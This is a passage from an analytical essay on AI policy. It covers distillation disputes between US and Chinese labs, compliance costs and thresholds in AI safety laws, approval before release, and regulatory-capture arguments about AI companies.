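Americans once learned from British industry in a similar way. Samuel Slater apprenticed in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. He left for America in 1789, despite the British ban on the emigration of skilled workers, and rebuilt the machines from memory in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, memorized what he could of the power loom, and had a working version built in Massachusetts.

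American patent law used to favour Americans who copied foreign inventions. From 1793 to 1836, inventors who lived abroad could not take out American patents, so they had no legal way to stop Americans from using their designs. When Congress let them apply, it charged British subjects $500 per application and Americans $30.

Swiss chemical firms copied German dyes, which Swiss patent law did not cover until 1907. Switzerland changed the law after Germany threatened tariffs. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave China a similar warning. He wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP" and that the US would consider sanctions for distillation that amounted to theft.

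The comparison is weaker in two respects. Slater needed nothing more from Arkwright after he reached Rhode Island, but a company that relies on distillation has to return to the teacher model whenever it improves. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Lowell also had no contract with the mills he visited, whereas a distiller uses the leader's own service on terms it has accepted and, in the cases the agencies describe, hides its identity to do so. A lab that closes such an account refuses to serve a competitor but leaves it free to learn elsewhere.

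Latecomers can also learn from other models. Sequoia Capital notes that a Western lab could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi when it built its model Inkling, while the equivalent use of GPT or Claude is prohibited. The labs' terms therefore bar American start-ups as well as Chinese ones from this use. Washington could also relax the restriction for friendly countries. *Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026) proposes a US-India corridor for permitted distillation, so that Chinese models don't set the terms for AI worldwide. India is also a latecomer, so access under this plan would depend on whether a country is a partner or a rival.

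Whether the ladder charge succeeds here depends on the reason for the restriction. A ban on fraudulent accounts needs no special justification, since fraud is wrong whoever is ahead. There is also a military reason, as Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). But the three agencies also describe distillation as "threatening U.S. technological leadership", and a wish to stay ahead, taken alone, is what List accused Britain of.

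The remedy also matters. The agencies advised American labs to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information about them. Stout and Lambert, who both oppose restrictions on open models, would also leave enforcement to the labs. The July letter that Microsoft and Nvidia promoted asks for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction. These measures leave the technique itself available. Sanctions that cut a whole company off from American technology would go much further.

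### The charge of hypocrisy over scraped data

Critics of the American labs reply that the labs object when others take their models' output, yet trained those models on books, articles and forum posts whose authors never agreed to it. Bot Populi calls this a "finders keepers" economy.

The companies' main reply is legal. OpenAI argues that training on publicly available material is fair use, the exception in American copyright law for certain uses that need no permission. In June 2025 a federal judge agreed with Anthropic that training on books it had bought was fair use, but rejected its claim that fair use also covered building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Defenders of the labs can add that a chatbot doesn't replace the novels it was trained on, while a distilled model competes directly with the model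 it was distilled from. They can also say that anyone may read a public web page, but customers must accept terms to use Claude.

These distinctions are real but not clear-cut. A chatbot that summarizes the news does compete with newspapers. Websites also have terms of service, and Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly violating its terms. American copyright law doesn't protect machine-written text with no human author, so the outputs the distillers took may have less legal protection than the material the labs took.

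The charge of hypocrisy is therefore largely fair, at least against labs that ignored website owners' terms. That doesn't mean distillers should be free to do as they like, since one could equally conclude that labs should pay authors and distillers should pay labs. Chinese developers are also poorly placed to make the charge, because they train on scraped text too.

### Leaders who are still climbing

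Britain had finished with its tariffs by the time it recommended free trade to others, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are still training larger models, so a limit on the most capable systems would restrict them first. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Willison noted.

That differs from List's Britain, but how much it reassures latecomers depends on the type of limit. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale, the latecomer's scores 90, and each gains 10 points a year. Under a ceiling of 105, the leader stops after six months and the latecomer catches up a year later. If both agree to halve their speed instead, the gap stays at 10 points, and the latecomer needs two years rather than one to reach the leader's present score. A restriction on distillation affects the leader very little, because it has no stronger model to learn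 from.

China is an unusual latecomer because its labs are clearly close behind those in the US. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, though China Daily is a state newspaper, and models with similar test scores can differ more in practical ability. Chinese labs may soon have a lead of their own to protect from later entrants. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable.

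### Using AI and building it

Most countries will never train a frontier model, with or without safety rules. According to Bot Populi, Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and in some countries one specialized AI chip costs 60–75% of average annual income per person. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models on the practical grounds of affordability, access and agency. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly emphasize affordable technology, local applications and a fair say in governance. A rule about how OpenAI tests its next model does not take any of these away unless it raises prices or closes off access.

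An AI model is closer to a machine tool than to cloth, so the objection List would have made, that Germany needed to make cloth and not just buy it, applies less directly. A Kenyan company that uses a foreign model to write accounting software is producing something, and its staff learn from the work. South Korea's industries also started out with a lot of foreign machinery.

The better objection is that a foreign supplier can cut a country off. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat independence as a matter of degree and ask how a government should divide a limited budget among data, computing power, models and the adaptation of AI to local languages and values. They recommend dividing it so that an extra rupee adds equally to independence in every area, and opening up to foreign AI until the added benefit only just covers the added risk. In their model, a greater risk of being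 cut off makes a country less open but doesn't change how it divides its budget. That seems wrong for a country that has just lost access to a foreign model, which would have good reason to spend more of its budget on building its own. Washington gave every government that depends on American AI such a reason in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

### Safety rules and industrial policy

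Chang objected to rules that took away the tools of development policy, and a safety rule for powerful models leaves nearly all of those tools in place. India could require tests of its strongest models and still fund its national AI programme, which has a budget of about $1.14 billion and supports computing infrastructure and models for Indian languages. *AI and the Global South* (2026), from the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, recommends flexible rules that combine safeguards with innovation, which assumes that a country can have both.

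The distinction holds only if a safety rule leaves the new industry a workable way to grow. South Korea's cheap loans would have achieved little if a foreign government could have stopped its steel mills from buying equipment. A Chinese lab that had to test its models for help with biological weapons could still hire engineers, borrow money and sell its product. If the United States put that lab on its Entity List, American firms would often need a licence to supply it with goods, software or technology, so Beijing's subsidies would buy it less.

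## Compliance costs, size thresholds and approval before release

Critics who say that safety rules protect leading companies from competition usually point to the cost of compliance. Writing a safety plan, hiring a lawyer and paying an auditor cost roughly the same whether a developer has fifty customers or fifty million, so a smaller developer spends a larger share of its income on them. This reasoning is sound, but it may not apply to AI law, because most AI safety laws exempt small developers from their heaviest duties.

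### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

A fixed compliance cost is the part of the cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the size of the company, so it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If the fixed cost is $2 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, a company with $100 million spends 2%, and a company with $4 million spends half.

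Even a heavy compliance cost doesn't always keep a company out of the market. Suppose a company must spend K to develop a product and F to comply with a rule, and expects to earn P from sales before subtracting either cost. Without the rule, it enters if P is greater than K. With the rule, it enters if P is greater than K + F. So the rule changes the decision only when P − K is between zero and F. If P − K is negative, the company would have stayed out anyway, and if it is larger than F, the company enters and pays to comply.

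For a $1 billion training run, that range is tiny. If many such projects had expected values of P − K spread evenly between a loss of $500 million and a gain of $500 million, a compliance cost of $2 million would stop one in 250 of those that would otherwise go ahead. Four engineers who plan to adapt an open model for dental clinics might need $200,000 and expect to earn $700,000, which is a gain of $500,000 without the rule. A compliance cost of $2 million would stop them, and so would one of $600,000.

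Established companies have a further advantage because they have already spent K. When a new rule arrives, their future profits need to cover only F, while a newcomer's must cover K as well. F also includes only the spending that the rule adds. The leading labs already test their models and publish safety frameworks, so a law that requires these things adds little to their spending. It could add more for a newcomer, which might otherwise have skipped them.

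A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the kind that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the upper end, the first year would cost 40% of revenue for a company that earns €1 million and 0.004% for one that earns €10 billion. Frontier developers have different duties, but a cost of this size would be negligible for them and could easily stop the four engineers.

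Training is also a fixed cost, and a far larger one than compliance. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that a developer pays heavily to train a model but very little to serve each extra user, so the largest seller has the lowest average cost. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Adding $2 million in compliance costs to a $1 billion training cost raises the total by 0.2%, which can hardly explain why there are so few frontier developers.

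Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, and F matters more there. Competition pushes P − K toward zero, so for many companies the rule determines whether they stay in the market. Some leave, prices rise until the others can afford F, and the market ends up with fewer and larger companies.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The AI safety laws are very new, so the best evidence on compliance costs comes from other laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. The GDPR restricts how companies collect and use personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its global revenue. It also covers companies outside the EU that serve people there.

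Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut their use of these vendors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

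By the end of 2018 both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but in advertising, which regulators had criticized most, concentration was still 6.3% higher. The law may still have had a lasting overall effect, because websites' use of vendors had been growing for more than a decade and might have grown further without it. On the other hand, websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

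The F/R model doesn't fully explain this result, because customers chose the vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they offered a better product or less legal risk. A hospital buying AI software could reason the same way. An exemption for small developers would not help them much if hospitals preferred companies that have to meet the legal standard.

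Janßen, Kesler and colleagues reported much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. Their model of entry resembles the one above, except that the law also reduces revenue and developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed.

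A compliance cost does more harm when developers can't predict which apps will succeed, because it also stops some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated from their model that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

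Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and then began the first large clear-out in the store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, where developers had to obey the same law, shrank by only about a tenth in the following quarters, and it had already been shrinking at a similar rate. Google had also improved its screening of new apps, which could account for some of the fall in entry.

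This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR removed a third of the apps. But Apple's store is an imperfect comparison. Apple charged developers $99 a year while Google charged $25 once, so many barely viable apps had probably left Apple's store already. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law evidently stopped some products, but a third is probably much too high an estimate.

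*Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2022) compared 909 news and media sites in the EU and the United States, using data from April 2017 to November 2019, and found almost no harm. European sites published as much new material as American ones and were no more likely to close, although their visitors looked at slightly fewer pages. Concentration among the companies that track visitors rose at first, but many of the smaller trackers came back within months. Lefrere and colleagues reached the same conclusion about content and survival in the version published in 2026.

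However, the sites that depended most on European visitors either made few measurable changes or found ways to resume tracking. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that strict compliance is cheap, because lax enforcement may have kept F low.

The short-run shift toward large vendors is the most secure finding across these studies. It is also the one Johnson and colleagues could time most precisely, with three quarters of the drop in vendor links occurring within two days of the deadline. The GDPR gives small companies only minor relief, mainly on record-keeping, so the moat argument ought to apply well to it, but AI legislators have mostly chosen a different design.

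### Whom the AI laws cover

Legislators can limit a law's coverage by model, usually with a compute threshold, or by company, using revenue or spending. The table lists the main laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Applies to | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Developers of general-purpose models, with a stricter tier that normally starts at 10^25 operations | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; in the stricter tier also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
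| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plans and reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
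| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, effective January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with duties that varied by size in the July version | Risk frameworks, independent evaluation and incident reports, without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill before Congress |
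| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Government approval before release | Introduced in December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Government safety standards, tests by government evaluators and liability for harm to third parties | Discussion draft |

A revenue threshold limits the share of revenue that a fixed compliance cost can take. If a duty starts at revenue of $500 million, a compliance cost of $5 million would take at most 1% of a covered company's revenue. The SB 53 framework and the RAISE Act can therefore do little harm through fixed costs alone, unless writing, publishing and updating a safety plan costs much more than expected. A developer with $500 million in revenue may still be losing money, but spending on computation would be a more likely cause than compliance.

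The four engineers with the dental software would have none of these frontier duties. SB 53 counts the computation a developer has used itself, so a company that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it does not become a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation, which few small companies could afford.

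Many latecomers abroad are also exempt for now. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) puts France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's 10^26 threshold, based on estimates of their training computation. The EU's stricter tier starts ten times lower, so a European challenger will reach it long before it reaches California's. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty for developers to evaluate their models outside the EU in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which include the EU but neither the United States nor China. The cost of mandatory evaluations is therefore not yet holding back developers in the other nineteen.

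Revenue is an imperfect measure of size. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales falls below a $500 million revenue threshold, although it could easily pay for a safety plan and might be training a very capable model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used spending on computation instead, which would have covered such a company. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is the opposite of the complaint that regulation protects large incumbents, and a legislator can't fully satisfy both because every exemption that protects small companies leaves out some models that may be dangerous.

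Frazier (2026) noted in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs. They could be right. A company near a threshold needs legal advice to find out whether it is exempt. Corporate customers may ask every supplier for documents that the law requires only from large ones, and large developers may pass on their own costs in higher prices. These costs are all smaller and less certain than those of a direct duty, and a start-up can refuse a customer's request more easily than a regulator's.

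Overlapping laws are a more concrete problem for developers above the size threshold. If California, New York, Illinois and the federal government each require a report in a different form, a developer pays F several times, although the overlap between the three states' disclosure laws reduces the total. Ripon Advance reported that the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Hashim and colleagues observed that, by December, none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. States could still demand more, and developers would have to follow several sets of rules.

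### How a compute threshold drifts

A threshold of 10^26 operations stays the same while computation gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of that size costs $100 million today and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. The same run would cost $25 million after five years and a little over $6 million after ten. A rule that once covered only a few rich companies would then cover a university laboratory or a mid-sized start-up, even though the legislature had not voted to change it.

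In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They gave each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. They also expected the number of newly covered models to rise every year.

The forecast counts models rather than companies, and a single lab may release several models a year, so 148 models could come from twenty or thirty developers. The drift also matters less where the law has a second test. Under SB 53, for example, a small developer that crosses 10^26 operations has to report serious incidents but does not need the full safety framework until its revenue passes $500 million.

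SB 1047 also had a $100 million cost test. The bill's drafters added it after critics complained that falling prices would bring many ordinary models under the bill, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). In the example above, $100 million would buy 4 × 10^26 operations after five years, so the compute threshold would in effect have risen as computation became cheaper.

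Another solution is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The threshold would rise as the leaders trained larger models, so latecomers could use more computation before the duties applied to them.

Whether latecomers should be exempt depends on the danger. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, a similar model will probably be able to do so in 2031, when far more companies can afford to build it. A moving threshold would exempt the later model even if nobody had found a defence in the meantime. A fixed threshold treats both models alike. This may be unfair to the latecomer, who has to meet a duty that the leader may have escaped, but the later model is no less dangerous because of that.

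This defence of fixed thresholds works only if computation is a good guide to danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it is. They point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved mainly through training to reason at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used too little computation for SB 1047 to have covered it. A compute threshold can therefore cover harmless models of the older kind while missing dangerous new ones.

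They would instead regulate companies, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argue that a high enough threshold would spare start-ups, reduce the pressure toward concentration, and need revising less often, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. Regulating companies would also cover risks that no single model creates, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm.

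A spending threshold can also miss capable models. A company that relies on distillation can get closer to the frontier for less money, and one that spends $300 million a year would be exempt under this example however capable its model became. The proposal gives the moat critic most of what they want, though it assumes that the most dangerous models will come from the biggest spenders. That assumption was reasonable for 2025, but falling costs weaken it every year.

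### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release exposes a company to delay and the risk of refusal, which a reporting requirement does not. Neither the delay nor the risk gets smaller as the company's revenue grows.

A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has $25 million in the bank when it submits its first model for a six-month review would run out of money a month before the review ends. An established developer that submits a similar model on the same day can keep selling its previous one while it waits. Delay also shortens the time a new model is on sale before competitors match it. If they usually do so within six months, a three-month review takes up half of that time, and a company with only one product loses more from this than a company with ten.

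Let p be the chance that the government refuses a model after the developer has already paid for training. The company now goes ahead only if (1 − p) × P is greater than K plus F. If a training run costs $1 billion and F is $2 million as before, a newcomer that expects to earn $1.2 billion goes ahead only if p is below about 16%. A leader with an existing customer base might expect $3 billion from the same model, so it goes ahead unless p exceeds about 67%. F is still negligible, but the approval requirement can now determine whether a company goes ahead, even at the frontier.

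Some of this discouragement is intended. If a developer abandons a model because the government would rightly have found it too dangerous, the rule has worked. The moat complaint is about safe models that a developer never builds because it can't predict what officials will decide. Officials also have some reason to be more cautious with a company that has no record of past releases, even if they want to be fair.

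Evidence from medical devices suggests that requiring approval before release does not always benefit the leader. Ariel Stern's 2017 study of American approvals found that the first device of a new type spent 34% (about 7.2 months) longer in review than the devices that followed it. If AI approval worked the same way, the first model with a new capability would wait longer than later ones. But Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be first in a new device market, as one would expect if long reviews are hardest on companies with little money. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines.

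The three federal AI proposals would all let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what a developer has to wait for. Hashim and colleagues explain that MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect put the Trump administration's present practice into law. Under SAFE AI, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The difference matters most when the agency is slow, because an understaffed agency would delay every model if developers needed its approval, but would let models through if it had to act to block them.

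Evaluators working inside a company could test a model during development, which might shorten the wait before release if there were enough evaluators. MONITOR and FRONTIER would instead rely on independent verification organizations. A newcomer might have trouble getting an appointment if the largest labs had already booked the few qualified ones.

A size exemption removes the wait for approval only while a company remains small. Suppose Congress exempted every developer with revenue below $500 million. A start-up that grew past that threshold could afford a compliance cost of $2 million, at most 0.4% of its revenue. But it would wait as long as Google for a decision, and the official would have the same power to refuse. Investors who back a small developer because it may become a large one would consider the future delay and possible refusal from the start.

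Exempting small companies from approval is also harder to justify than exempting them from paperwork. A missing transparency report from a company with ten employees does limited harm, but a model that can plan a cyberattack is equally dangerous whoever built it. An exemption for weak models avoids this problem because it applies to companies of any size, but only when the model poses little risk.

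Legislators can limit the agency's discretion by publishing the tests in advance, requiring written reasons for a refusal, and letting developers appeal. They can limit delay by setting a deadline after which a model counts as approved. The deadline would keep a start-up from running out of money while it waits, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever the agency had too few staff to finish its review in time.

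## Company lobbying and the capture of regulators

The burden of a safety rule depends on its thresholds, deadlines and exemptions, and companies lobby over all of them. Critics say the leading AI companies go further and ask for regulation because it would protect them from competition. Economists have three main theories of why a company might want regulation.

### Why a company might want regulation

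The classic theory comes from Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and operated "primarily for its benefit". Established companies would rather control who may enter their industry than ask the government for money, because new companies would enter to claim a share. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

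Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so he expected lower limits where rail journeys were short, and higher ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road quality had no statistically significant effect on the six-wheel limits, although Stigler wrote that all three factors were significant.

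The truck limits fit the idea that interests shape rules, but they fit less well with Stigler's claim that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry it governs. The trucking companies' competitors, the railroads, pressed for the limits, and farmers opposed them. Stigler also observed that politics tends to favour small companies. When the federal government set quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%.

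Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and a retrospective in ProMarket says he overclaimed. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a softer version of Stigler's theory, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. On this view, a safety rule can serve both the public and incumbents. For example, proof that a new drug is safe may be good for patients, but large companies can afford it more easily than small ones.

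Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a single company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In their model, one large company sets the price and many small rivals produce whatever is profitable at that price. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they produce less, and the large company can charge more for the same output. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

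How far the price rises depends on the market. Let m be the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and s the large company's market share. Let e be the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and f the percentage by which the rivals raise their output. For small changes, the price that the large company can charge at its old output rises by

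m × (1 − s)f ÷ [(1 − s)f + e].

Suppose the large company has 60% of the market, f is 1.25 and e is 0.5. The price then rises by half of m. If a rule adds $2 to the rivals' cost per unit and 50 cents to the large company's, the price rises by $1 and the large company earns 50 cents more on each unit. If buyers are more sensitive to price and e is 2, the same rule raises the price by only 40 cents, and the large company earns 10 cents less on each unit.

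This condition makes the moat critique less plausible for laws that require safety plans but exempt small developers. A safety plan is a fixed cost and doesn't raise anyone's marginal cost, so it helps the leader only if it drives rivals out or keeps them from entering. If small developers are exempt, they bear none of the cost and the leader loses. A company that wanted to use an AI law against start-ups should therefore oppose exemptions for them, or ask for duties that add to the cost of serving each user, such as monitoring every conversation.

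Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, added a political explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. While reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws for moral reasons, which gives the laws a public justification, and bootleggers support them because they make money selling illegal alcohol while the bars are shut.

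Yandle's theory predicts that companies that stand to gain from a rule will often back it alongside sincere campaigners. A company's support is therefore poor evidence against the rule.

### The licensing proposal and its critics

The critics' best example comes from OpenAI. On May 16, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licences. He suggested that the threshold might include the ability to help create new biological agents. He also asked the senators not to burden small companies, researchers and open-source projects. Six days later, OpenAI repeated that projects below a high threshold should need neither licences nor audits.

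Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), replied in June by applying Yandle's theory to AI. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from "government-blessed AI vendors" as the bootleggers. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win, and cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after which the biggest American banks grew even bigger. Peltzman also blames that law for the disappearance of many small banks. But banks can grow for other reasons, and Andreessen did not estimate how large the biggest banks would have been without the law.

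In July, Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". Confino (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate* that his firm declined to give examples when a reporter asked which companies he meant. Confino also notes that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, itself a big company.

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who runs a fund for AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. That autumn, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis rejected the accusation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google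 so that he could speak freely about the danger, so his warnings are hard to explain as an attempt to protect Google.

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member advisory board on AI safety, and a16z objected in a Wall Street Journal op-ed that none of the members represented start-ups. That complaint was reasonable, but a16z also said that the "true purpose" of AI regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive start-ups. As evidence it quoted Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's president calling for safeguards, though their statements are equally consistent with sincere worry.

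JD Vance brought the argument into government at the Paris summit in February 2025, when he said that if a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is good advice, and it applies equally when an incumbent asks for no regulation.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Amodei replied within days that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers.

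Amodei's point about the exemption is strong, and Salop and Scheffman's condition supports it. His point about customers is weaker, because start-ups that build on Kimi are a competitor's customers, not Anthropic's. Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's influence. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, hiring and other subjects that have little to do with frontier safety.

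The accusation has continued since that exchange. An op-ed by the head of an advocacy group, the Washington Examiner's *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), quotes Sacks's line and accuses Anthropic of pulling the ladder up by supporting liability, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. Export limits are a poor example because they reduce sales for Nvidia, one of Anthropic's suppliers, and American start-ups can still buy the chips. Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

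### How companies try to influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and think tank experts, mostly in the United States, who had seen the lobbying up close. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

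| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Deference to executives as technical experts |
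| Influence on the media | 7 | Promotion of industry views in the press |

Most interviewees feared that lobbying would produce weak rules or none. Companies using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and in two of those the interviewee doubted that it was happening. An economist said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. An executive at a think tank said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, so developers were not seeking protection from competitors. The executive's reason no longer holds, because the companies now have large revenues to protect.

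The seventeen interviews by Wei and colleagues are useful mainly for their explanations. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors up to the same level. This is an example of raising rivals' costs. Wei and colleagues also reported that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The sample is small and was chosen partly for convenience, so the counts don't measure how often companies use each method. The interviews also took place before the fights over California's bills.

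Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a good rule that companies lobbied for would not qualify, nor would a bad rule that legislators wrote without industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is more alarmed. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) he argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the injustices that could follow, and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. He defines capture as powerful organizations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. This is narrower than Wei and colleagues' definition because it leaves out companies that get a rule dropped. His argument gives legislators a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but it doesn't show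 that capture has occurred.

### What the companies asked for

The companies' positions on actual proposals are better evidence than speeches. The table lists the main ones. A dash means a company took no clear public position of its own.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | a16z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2023 | Proposed it for the most capable models | Asked for developers to report large training runs | Preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator | Chief AI scientist opposed regulating research and development | Opposed |
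| EU AI Act | Argued that general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves; signed the code of practice in 2025 | Signed the code | Lobbied against the high-risk label; signed the code with reservations | Refused to sign the code | — |
| California SB 1047 | Opposed | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California SB 53 | Asked the state to accept federal or EU commitments instead | Endorsed | — | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Objected to rules on how developers build models |
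| New York RAISE Act | Supported the signed version | Called the 2025 bill too broad; supported the signed version | — | Opposed through an industry group | Opposed |
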